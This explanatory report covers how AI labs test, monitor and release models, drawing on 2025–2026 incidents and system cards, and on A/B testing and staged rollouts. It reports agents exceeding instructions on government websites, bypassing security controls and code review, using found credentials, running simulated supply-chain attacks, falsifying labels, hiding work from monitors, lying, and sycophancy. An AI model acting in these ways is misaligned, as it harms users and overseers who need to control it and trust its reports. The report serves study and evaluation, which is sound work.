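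OpenAI kept the largest planned run on hold for longer while it strengthened the isolation of its research systems, so that one compromised component could not by itself give a model access to the internet or to other internal networks. It also wanted broader monitoring and more evidence from smaller runs that its models behaved well, though someone still had to judge when that evidence was strong enough.

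The new monitoring starts with detectors that read a model's internal activity at every token. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions in more depth. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity, just as labs take the cautious option when doubts about dangerous capabilities remain unresolved.

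OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model's answers and actions, including those generated during training, adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to produce them. The share varies considerably between workloads.

On August 28, OpenAI restarted the large run under the new requirements but kept some smaller experiments on hold. Anthropic had also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

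OpenAI paused training of its latest models again on September 25. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) traces the decision to the behaviour of the company's agents on federal websites over the summer. Hours before the pause, OpenAI had disclosed that the agents went beyond their instructions while searching these sites. At the Department of Education, agents found developer keys for accessing government data, although they collected only public information. In another case, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again in future.

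Both halts followed agents' actions on real systems. An incident proves that a fault exists, but to restart, a lab has to show that the fault is gone or contained, which is much harder. The September disclosures, which concerned events from the summer, show that a lab may learn about misbehaviour weeks after it happens and may restart training before it finds out. Because of that timing, they don't establish that the safeguards added in August had failed.

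### A gate before internal use

OpenAI had given employees access to its long-running model before it discovered that the model would work around security controls. For Astra, OpenAI added an alignment evaluation that a model has to pass before employees can use it. The company then restricted Astra's use for a period before making it more widely available internally as a coding agent. OpenAI applied monitoring throughout and paused any work that did not comply.

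The restricted period is useful because a test before internal use can only find fairly common faults. Suppose a model takes a seriously objectionable action in 0.06% of tasks. An evaluation of 500 representative tasks would show no such action about 74% of the time. If employees then gave the model 50,000 tasks, it would take about 30 such actions. Tests that concentrate on risky situations find more faults per run, but only in the situations they cover. Limited use also exposes the model to situations that the test's designers did not foresee, though it puts the company's own systems at some risk.

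There is some evidence that passing such tests predicts better behaviour. When OpenAI improved the long-running model's results on tests built from its failures, it found that the model also behaved more safely in use. The failures happened partly because models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and training them to remember helped. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. But it had added monitoring and given users more control at the same time, so the model's improvement on the tests can't fully explain this.

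### Tests built from incidents

The Hugging Face incident had centred on difficult problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden code called a flag. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems and planted a second flag in the software surrounding the test. A model could get this flag only by attacking a system outside its assignment, which took about as much effort as solving one of the easier ExploitGym problems. Security researchers call this kind of bait a honeypot.

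At maximum reasoning effort and without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the bait in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, even though it solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs.

OpenAI also tested how the models responded to other obstacles and temptations. Codex, its coding agent, has a feature called Auto-review, in which a second model can block risky commands. One test starts just after Auto-review has refused a command. Another shows the model a warning or an access error. A third gives an agent a browsing task and access to a simulated message board containing improper instructions, such as telling it to disclose private information. Other tests have the model use office applications, where it might send data to the wrong person or make an unauthorised purchase.

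| What the test counts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking a planted target | 55.4% | 0% |
| Retrying or bypassing a blocked command | 5% | 0% |
| Working around a warning | 64% | 19% |
| Following improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Causing harm in office applications | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with a policy on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The last two rows show how much a result depends on the harness. Without the written policy, the models were 15.4 percentage points apart. With the policy, which users get by default, they were 5 points apart because it prevented many of Sol's mistakes. The comparison without the policy shows more clearly what training had changed, but the one with it better indicates what a customer would have gained from the new model.

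A test based on a past incident can end up checking only whether the lab has fixed the specific problem that incident revealed. OpenAI did not train Astra on honeypots built to resemble this test, although it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks. OpenAI built the tests of blocked commands and warnings after Astra's training had ended, so Astra could not have trained on them. Developers will lose that safeguard with later models if they use the same tests to guide training.

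The comparison may also favour Astra in some places. OpenAI repeatedly revised the message-board test to draw out misbehaviour. If it did so by watching how Sol failed, the final version may be better at exposing Sol's weaknesses than Astra's. OpenAI cautions that the honeypot test covers only two planted services and offers limited evidence about other tasks.

### Replaying real work

A lab can cover a broader range of situations by replaying tasks that people have given to its models. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its employees' past use of Codex, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had Sol and Astra each produce a new ending. An AI model simulated the tools' responses and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace. A monitor then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 is an action that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object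 to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Level 4 is an action that is part of a broader misaligned plan.

Sol received 73 flags at level 3 or above, and Astra received 34 (0.063% of tasks). Neither received any at level 4. If the models were equally likely to be flagged, a gap this large would occur by chance less than one time in 1,000. Astra was also flagged less often for minor misbehaviour, on 13.6% of tasks compared with 19.5% for Sol, but it searched for credentials more often.

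In the flagged cases, Astra was still doing the work users wanted by methods they hadn't authorised. When asked to investigate duplicate notifications, it found a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages as that service. In another task, it changed a deployment script to get around a rule that only reviewed code could go live.

Replays have the advantage of using tasks from real work, so common situations count for more than rare ones. But they are imperfect imitations. When OpenAI asked a model to pick the genuine ending from a pair, it chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, rather than the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. The tasks also came from OpenAI's own engineers, and the company warns against treating the results as a direct measure of safety among its customers.

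The monitor may also have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour than Sol's, because it relied on the models' written reasoning and Astra's tends to be shorter and less revealing. To explain the whole difference in serious flags, the share of serious misbehaviour that the monitor caught would have to be less than half as large for Astra as for Sol. OpenAI could test this by having people review a random sample of unflagged tasks from each model, although the sample would need to be large because such misbehaviour is rare.

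In *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects to drawing qualitative conclusions about alignment from counts of flags on everyday tasks, and says he made the same objection to Anthropic. The objection is strong against inferring that a model will behave well in a rare crisis, because 54,000 coding tasks may not include one. It matters less if a lab only wants to know whether its engineers would see less ordinary overreach from Astra than from Sol.

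### Why an outside test gave a worse result

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra in a different situation and found more cause for concern. AISI had seen the problem in its own work that summer, when it ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI catalogued 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

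AISI then built a simulation in which Astra had to solve a difficult hacking challenge after earlier attempts had failed. Internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In some runs, Astra carried out simulated supply-chain attacks, trying to get malicious code into open-source software that other people use. It created fake identities and made useful contributions to win developers' trust. The system card gives figures for how often Astra did this under two versions of the instructions.

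| What the instructions said about internet access | Runs with out-of-scope attacks |
|---|---|
| Nothing explicit | 60 of 499 (12%) |
| More clearly not allowed | 2 of 500 (0.4%) |

In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, published on September 28, AISI reported that Astra carried out these attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. OpenAI's tests had suggested that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorisation.

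Both results can be correct, because the tests measured misbehaviour in different situations. OpenAI's honeypot was a service next to the assigned target. AISI's simulation offered outside targets, and in one version the rules did not mention the internet. A model may learn to leave neighbouring systems alone without learning to treat anything the rules don't mention as forbidden. Ability may also matter, because a supply-chain attack takes many steps, and a weaker model that was just as willing might not have got far enough to count.

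Astra's beliefs about the simulation make the result harder to interpret. AI models generated all the responses from AISI's simulated tools, and Astra sometimes noticed inaccuracies in them. If Astra attacks only targets it correctly recognises as fake, the test overstates the danger. But models from other developers have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before taking unauthorised actions, so a model's belief that its environment is simulated isn't much protection. AISI was running further experiments to find out how much this belief influenced Astra.

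The simulation also showed that Astra could reason about the rules and still break them. In a subset of runs chosen as more likely to lead to trouble, its reasoning always covered what was in scope. It often asked for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

Averaging these results with OpenAI's would make little sense, since nobody knows how often either situation arises in use. Clearer instructions cut the rate of attacks by a factor of about 30, which suggests a simple precaution. A lab can put explicit limits into its own harness, since it can't rely on every customer to write them.

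### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because of the model's behaviour in internal tests. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises a report in *The Wall Street Journal*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, told the newspaper that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the report did not name. The model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on how it reported its work to users. These two faults make each other worse, because someone who leaves an agent to work alone may have only the agent's own account to show that it overstepped.

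The previous model is a convenient standard because labs can run the same test on both models in the same harness, and an artificial situation may distort both results in a similar way. But the standard is easy to meet if the previous model behaved badly, and too strict if that model did unusually well on the test by chance. A more capable model can also do more damage each time it misbehaves, so an unchanged rate of misbehaviour may be unacceptable.

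As with capability scores, the new model may be worse even if the difference isn't statistically significant. If the old model oversteps in 3% of 500 runs and the new one in 5% of 500 different runs, the 95% interval for the change extends from a fall of 0.4 percentage points to a rise of 4.4. A lab that considers a rise of 2 points unacceptable should hold back the model or run more tests.

### When a model suspects a test

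All these results are less reliable if a model behaves better when it treats a situation as a test. In 2025, The Decoder reported on a study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tried training methods to reduce covert misbehaviour. Signs that the models recognised the tests cast doubt on the study's results.

The possible error depends on how often a model suspects a test. If it does so in a share *a* of runs,

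measured rate = *a* × *r*(suspecting) + (1 − *a*) × *r*(not suspecting).

The worst case that the lab can still estimate simply is that the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test. Its rate of misbehaviour when it suspects nothing is then the measured rate divided by 1 − *a*. The table applies this to a measured rate of 1%.

| Share of runs in which the model suspects a test | Rate when it doesn't |
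|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 95% | 20% |

Apollo's tests of GPT-6 Astra fall in the middle of this range. Astra mentioned the possibility of an evaluation in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest reasoning effort and in 50.6% at the highest. In a simulated research task, it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. If Astra suspected a test in half of those runs and behaved perfectly in all of them, its rate in the others would be about 0.34%. Evaluation awareness alone could hide a rate as high as Sol's only if Astra suspected a test in more than 99% of runs. Astra may suspect tests more often than it mentions them, but probably not that often. Apollo, however, did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, partly because it had only three days for testing.

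Clean results are much weaker evidence of good behaviour when a model often suspects it is being tested. If a model suspected a test in 95% of 500 runs and never misbehaved, only 25 of the runs would show how it acts when it doesn't suspect one. Finding no misbehaviour in 25 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%, at 95% confidence.

Models don't always behave better when they suspect they are being tested. Hsu and Arnesen found no significant difference in behaviour when they told models about an evaluation, and a model that thinks it is in a toy environment may become careless. OpenAI therefore looks for cases in which a model's reasoning about grading or monitoring seems to have led to its good behaviour. This method relies on interpreting the reasoning, which may not show the real cause of the behaviour. An experiment that varies the cues suggesting a test, while keeping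 the task the same, provides better evidence.

A lab can also compare how often a model mentions tests during an evaluation and during ordinary work. In the replayed Codex tasks, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness 9.6% of the time and Sol's 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had shown awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, raised the concern that Astra might be behaving well only to pass OpenAI's tests. The result is reassuring about awareness the models put into words, but this comparison would not detect unspoken awareness.

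Monitoring real use is only a partial remedy, because Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to. Covert underperformance is especially hard to detect because it can look like an honest mistake. It would matter most in safety research, where labs increasingly rely on models to help develop tests and safeguards for later models. AISI found no cases of Astra sabotaging such research unprompted, and very few in which it refused to help. Apollo came closer to finding covert underperformance in a labelling task, where Astra falsified some labels and, in some of those cases, then repeated the false claim to a person or withheld a correction. Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 further runs in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do.

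A lab can look for covert underperformance by comparing a model's work on safety research with its work on equally difficult problems in other fields. A consistent gap would be a reason to investigate, although it could also mean that the safety problems were harder. The lab can check the work directly when it knows the right answer, but for open research questions it often doesn't, and has to rely more on the model's reasoning. OpenAI has said it will not accept a further decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations.

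## Choosing product settings with user tests and staged rollouts

After a lab clears a model for release, it still has to decide how the product will use it. The product team chooses which version of the model to serve and writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the software sends with every conversation. The team also sets the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before answering, and decides what the model remembers and how its answers appear on screen. Users may notice a change in any of these settings as much as a new model.

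Raising a model's reasoning effort, for example, usually produces better work, but users wait longer and reach their usage limits sooner. Willison (2026) asked three GPT-5.6 models for the same drawing at six levels of effort. The cheapest attempt cost 0.71 cents and the most expensive 48.55 cents, almost 70 times as much, partly because the models have different prices. Offline tests can measure quality and delay, but they can't show which combination customers prefer.

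### How an A/B test works

A product team can compare two versions with an A/B test, which assigns users to versions at random. If users could choose, enthusiasts would try the new version first, and their enthusiasm would look like an effect of the model. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference too large to be explained by chance must come from the version. Each user normally keeps the same version for the whole test. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (2026) describes a common way to assign versions. The operators of an AI design tool used each user's ID to sort people into 1,000 buckets, then gave 100 buckets the existing version and another 100 the new one.

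Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) explains how the company tested a model that suggests edits while a programmer types. Before each test, the team specified the metrics it hoped to improve and the guardrail metrics, which must not get significantly worse. The guardrails included how many suggestions people accepted, dismissed or ignored, and how many accepted characters were still in the file 30 seconds and 5 minutes later. A single metric would have been easy to misread, because a model that makes more suggestions may get more of them accepted while also interrupting people more often. The team counted at most 35,000 retained characters per user, which keeps a few very heavy users from dominating the average.

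The tests lasted 5 to 14 days, and most ran for at least a week because people work differently on different days. Detecting a small change also takes many users. The groups consist of different people, so the team can't reduce the error by pairing results, as it can when two models take the same offline test. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 41% in the share of users who return the next day, the team needs about 38,000 users in each group.

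The team also needs a rule for when to stop a test. If two versions are identical and a team checks the results ten times at equal intervals, stopping as soon as a difference is significant at the 5% level, it will find a false difference about 19% of the time. A simple safeguard is to fix the end date and stop earlier only if the new version is clearly doing harm. Stopping early for harm may lead the team to reject a good candidate, but it won't lead the team to accept one that only looked better by chance. Microsoft tested 24 candidates live and ended four of the tests early, in most cases because interim results showed clear regressions.

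As with offline scores, a guardrail metric can get worse without showing a significant change. GitHub Copilot waits 200 milliseconds before showing a stored suggestion, to avoid interrupting typing. Microsoft tested removing the delay but kept it. Without the delay, suggestions appeared 8.9% sooner. Dismissals rose by an estimated 14.4%, which was not significant, but the margin was 25.9 points either way, so the true effect could have been anything from a fall of 11% to a rise of 40%.

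### Testing the model together with its settings

The same model can pass or fail depending on the software around it. Microsoft compared its final model with the two older models it was meant to replace, once with the existing editor software and once with four changes to it. The table shows the differences from the older models, with 95% margins.

| Measure | New model only | New model and changed software |
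|---|---|---|
| Suggestions dismissed | +12.2% (± 12.2) | −10.1% (± 9.9) |
| Accepted characters kept for 5 minutes | −11.6% (± 7.8) | −2.4% (± 6.0) |
| Suggestions accepted | +2.9% (± 7.5) | +4.4% (± 7.4) |
| Time until a suggestion appears | −10.8% (± 1.6) | −11.0% (± 1.1) |

A team that had tested only the model would have concluded that it annoyed people and should not be released. The fall in dismissals with the changed software is uncertain, because it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the 12 metrics that Microsoft tracked. Better evidence comes from a separate test of one of the four changes, which stopped suggestions the user had ignored from reappearing in another form. With the model held fixed, that change alone cut dismissals by 22.4%, which is far too large a drop to be due to chance.

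Few users could have reported such differences. In an internal trial of the new model, Microsoft asked roughly 200 active users whether the quality of suggestions had changed. Of the 25 who answered, 22 had noticed no change and three thought the quality had improved.

Offline tests were a poor substitute for live ones. Across 20 candidates that completed a live test, none of the relationships Microsoft highlighted between offline and live results was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. One offline test replayed recorded editing sessions and scored the suggestions. In the first phase of the project, candidates that scored higher on it tended to have more suggestions dismissed (a rank correlation of 0.84), apparently because they made more suggestions. In the offline test that best matched dismissals, an AI judge was told whether the original user had accepted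 an earlier suggestion in the same place. Each phase had only 8 to 10 live tests, so these patterns are hints about which offline tests to improve.

Some candidates wrote the right code but inserted it one or more lines away from where it belonged. Neither the offline tests nor the live metrics detected this, and Microsoft's staff found it by using the product. The team turned such failures into a test of 19 cases, which it ran on later versions before any other test. Most of the candidates that Microsoft rejected in the first phase had visible faults, such as misplaced or duplicated code.

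### What engagement can and can't show

Good results are harder to define for a chat product than for a code completion tool. An accepted code suggestion that is still in place five minutes later was probably useful, but a long conversation may mean that the user enjoyed it, needed it or couldn't get a straight answer.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta developed models for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tested every update for seven days, typically with 10% of traffic on the new model and 10% on the current one. It judged success by engagement breadth (how regularly people used the product) and engagement depth (how much they used it, averaged over those who used it at all). Seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch raised both.

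Version 12 was the exception. Meta trains its models with a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored version 12's answers higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with a usual range of 50 to 65%. In the live test, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The new version had learned to get high scores from the reward model in ways that didn't carry over to people. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

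Depth, the average use per active user, is hard to interpret because a new version can change who is in the average. If 100 people use a product for 10 minutes each, and a new version keeps all of them and attracts 20 more who stay for 2 minutes, average use falls by 13% although nobody uses it less. The team also needs to look at total use per assigned user.

The live test could expose the reward model's error because Meta wanted engagement and measured it directly. But more engagement may not have been good for users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, describes a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The participants who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Their difficulties may have caused the heavy use rather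 than resulted from it, but either way, a rise in use is a doubtful sign that a chatbot is helping people.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In spring 2025, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and GPT-4o was its default model. OpenAI was preparing an update to make better use of memory, newer data and user feedback. Engineers built many versions with slightly different recipes. Each of the main changes had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

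One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model's sycophancy included validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions, as well as giving compliments.

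OpenAI picked the handful of versions with the best scores for intelligence and safety, then tested them on a small number of users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a version known internally as HH clearly did best, as users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Its results on the automated tests, including those of behaviour, were generally good, but some of the experts who try out each model by hand thought HH felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have resolved this disagreement, and it based its decision on the user and automated tests.

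The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. Complaints began at once. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that free users had it back by Tuesday morning and that paying users would follow later that day.

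OpenAI's account and the *Times* investigation, which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, agree on this outline but differ in emphasis.

| Point | OpenAI | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
|---|---|---|
| What the live test showed | The users who tried the model seemed to like it | They also returned more often, and return rates had become an important measure |
| What the testers warned of | A change in tone and a feeling that something was off. Hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy | HH was too eager to validate users, and the Model Behavior team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy |
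| Cause | Probably several changes in combination | Too much weight on exchanges that users had liked |
| Version restored | An earlier one with more balanced responses | A March version called GG, which was itself sycophantic |

The second row matters most for judging the decision. Overruling the testers was an understandable mistake if they had only a vague unease, but if they had already named the fault, OpenAI could have checked for it before launch, for example by giving both versions a few hundred bad plans and counting how often each endorsed them. Anthropic had already developed a test of this kind in 2022.

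The last row shows that a rollback may not fully fix a problem. GG resisted flattery better than HH but was still too flattering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose the version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI had also trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then judged it partly on thumbs-up ratings, so the live test was not an independent check on the effects of training. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the rollback, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Meta used predictions of thumbs-up reactions more cautiously. It found signals from live users noisy even after heavy filtering, so it relied mainly on the preferences of trained annotators and used the predictions only to help select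 training examples.

In its two statements, OpenAI promised these changes:

- Faults of behaviour, including personality, can block a launch, even when the A/B test looks good and the evidence is a tester's judgement.
- The release process includes tests for sycophancy.
- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision.
- Some updates go first to volunteers, who give direct feedback in an "alpha" phase.
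- Training gives much more weight to long-term satisfaction when it uses feedback.
- The company announces even subtle updates and lists their known limitations.

Volunteers differ from ordinary users, so an alpha phase is useful for finding faults but not for estimating how common they are. Testers will also sometimes dislike a harmless change, so a lab that always deferred to them would hold back good updates. Turning a tester's unease into a quick, specific test makes the lab less likely to block a good update or release a bad one.

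### Three changes to Claude Code

Over about six weeks in 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes in the settings around its models, none of which changed the models' weights.

Claude Code had used high reasoning effort by default since the release of Opus 4.6 in February. Some users found that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results with much less delay on most tasks, so the company made it the default on March 4. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less capable. Anthropic added notices and a menu to make the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium, and the company reversed the change on April 7.

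Anthropic's internal tests had detected the loss of quality, but the company underestimated how much customers would mind it. An average can also hide a larger loss on the hardest tasks, which may be the ones people remember. A trial that randomly gave new users one default or the other would have measured their reactions before everyone was affected, but Anthropic's account mentions only internal evaluations and testing.

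Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in a session so that the model can see why it made each edit. Resuming a long session after a break takes a lot of computation because the servers no longer have the text ready and must process it all again. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team gave the example of a session with 900,000 tokens, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. On March 26, Anthropic shipped a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug made the software delete it again at every later turn. Claude kept working but lost track of what it was doing and why, and it repeated itself.

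The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several layers of software tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions resumed after being left idle. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which hid the bug in most command-line sessions even when staff tested a public build. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on April 10.

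Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot. When Anthropic released the model on April 16, it added a line to the system prompt limiting it to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task required more detail. Anthropic had tested the line internally for several weeks and found no regression in the evaluations it ran. While investigating the complaints, staff removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20.

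Anthropic gives no margin of error for the 3% drop, and a broad set of evaluations will sometimes produce one bad result by chance. But the same drop appeared in two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The only downside of withdrawing the line was some lost brevity, so the company didn't need strong evidence to act.

The three changes affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Records of how the agent worked might have been more informative than the complaints. InfoQ describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from studying the code first to editing it first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of her claims. Still,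 a lab can track a pattern like this for each release before users complain.

Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use exactly the same build as customers. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every model for each change to the system prompt, and to introduce any change that might reduce intelligence gradually. It wants to give its automated code reviewer more context, too. When it reran the reviewer on the faulty code with all the relevant files, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't. That is encouraging, but a test on code already known to be faulty can't show how many false alarms the reviewer would raise on sound code.

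### A wrong measure and a narrow test

To catch the problem with the GPT-4o update, OpenAI needed to measure something other than whether users liked the model, such as how often it endorsed a bad plan. A larger A/B test would not have helped, because testing with ten times as many users would only have made the company more confident that people liked HH, which was true.

When Anthropic tested the length limit, it rightly measured the effect on coding quality, but its evaluations covered too little of the work customers do. A broader set revealed the problem. Catching the reasoning bug required tests on the build customers use, in which someone leaves a session for an hour and returns. More testing of a familiar kind would have helped in both cases.

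The two cases also had different early signs. At OpenAI, the metrics looked good but people who knew the product well disagreed with them, which is a reason to doubt that the metrics measured the right things. At Anthropic, customers reported a fault that staff couldn't reproduce. A lab in that position should obtain a customer's exact version, settings and session history before concluding that nothing has changed.

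### Releasing a change in stages

In a staged rollout, a lab gives a new version to a small share of users and increases the share in steps. After each step comes a soak period, during which the lab leaves the version unchanged and watches for problems. OpenAI had tried HH on a small group, but it then went from the start of the rollout to all users in about a day, and most of its monitoring came afterwards. A more cautious procedure would look like this:

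1. Write down the target metric, the guardrails and the results that would stop the rollout. Name someone who can stop it, and check that the previous version still works.
2. Have staff use the exact build, system prompt and default settings that customers will get.
3. Give the new version to about 1% of users, chosen at random, for several days. This is enough to find crashes, runaway costs and common serious faults. The operators of the AI design tool spent four days at 1% per group.
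4. Increase the share to about 10%, with a control group of the same size, for at least a full week. Compare the metrics and read a random sample of conversations from both groups.
5. Release the version to everyone except a small control group that keeps the old one for some weeks, so that slow effects can show.
6. If a stopping condition is met at any stage, restore the old version first and look for the cause afterwards.

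The lab should introduce one change at a time, or give separate changes to separate random groups, because otherwise it can't tell which change caused a problem. The percentage of users to include at each stage depends on the size of the product. One per cent of ChatGPT's users in April 2025 was 5 million people, which is far more than a test needs and enough that a bad change could do considerable harm.

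The early stages of a rollout can miss rare faults. A lab needs about 3/*p* conversations for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in a share *p* of them, or about 30,000 for one that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. The calculation is the same as for clean runs of a behaviour test, and it assumes that conversations are independent. If the fault depends on something unusual about the user, such as a language or a very long history, many conversations with the same few people add little chance of finding it.

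Someone also has to recognise the fault. If only one affected user in 100 reports it, the lab needs about 3 million conversations for a 95% chance of receiving at least one report. If staff read a random 1,000 of the 30,000 conversations, they have less than a 10% chance of seeing an example. Reports are especially unlikely when nobody is watching the model work. One user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a drop in quality is obvious to a person at the keyboard but goes unnoticed in an automated pipeline "until 3 tasks downstream".

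Some of the most serious harms are rare and hard for the affected person to report. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries put at 560,000 people. If a new version doubled that rate, a trial with about 34,000 users in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, provided that the lab checked their conversations for such signs. In spring 2025, OpenAI searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation but did not yet check for signs of psychosis or mania, so a trial of any size would have failed to detect the increase.

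## Who decides, under what pressure, and who checks

The testers who thought OpenAI's GPT-4o update felt slightly off had no power to stop it. Whether a bad result delays a release depends partly on who receives it, how close the launch is, and whether anyone outside the company can see the result and act on it.

### From the test team to the final decision

At OpenAI, staff run automated evaluations on every model that the Preparedness Framework covers and compile the results into a Capabilities Report. They send it to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal panel, which can determine whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for slower, deeper tests. If the model has crossed one, a Safeguards Report sets out the planned protections and the remaining risk. SAG can then recommend release, more testing or stronger safeguards.

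The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision. OpenAI's leadership also appoints SAG's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who decides the group's position. Leadership can act without SAG, which cannot "filibuster". The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI says that the committee is independent and that company leaders brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases. Tech Brew, summarising an investigation by *The New Yorker*, reports that allies of Sam Altman, the chief executive, now fill the board. If so, the board may be reluctant to overrule him.

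These rules date from April 2025 and may not last. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework.

Under Anthropic's policy until February 2026, staff wrote a capability report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. They had to share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Anthropic set up the trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, and gave it the power to elect directors. Version 3 of the policy relies on regular Risk Reports instead of fixed conditions for release. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval to choose reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly.

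Google DeepMind's process is less clear to outsiders. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches an alert threshold needs a response plan, which internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve. That version doesn't name a final decision-maker or give any outside body the power to reverse a decision.

### Time and launch dates

Outside evaluators often get a model only days before its release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the testing periods that labs and evaluators have disclosed, using research by Claude and some manual checks.

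| Model | Evaluator | Documented testing time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks, with access 4 weeks before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
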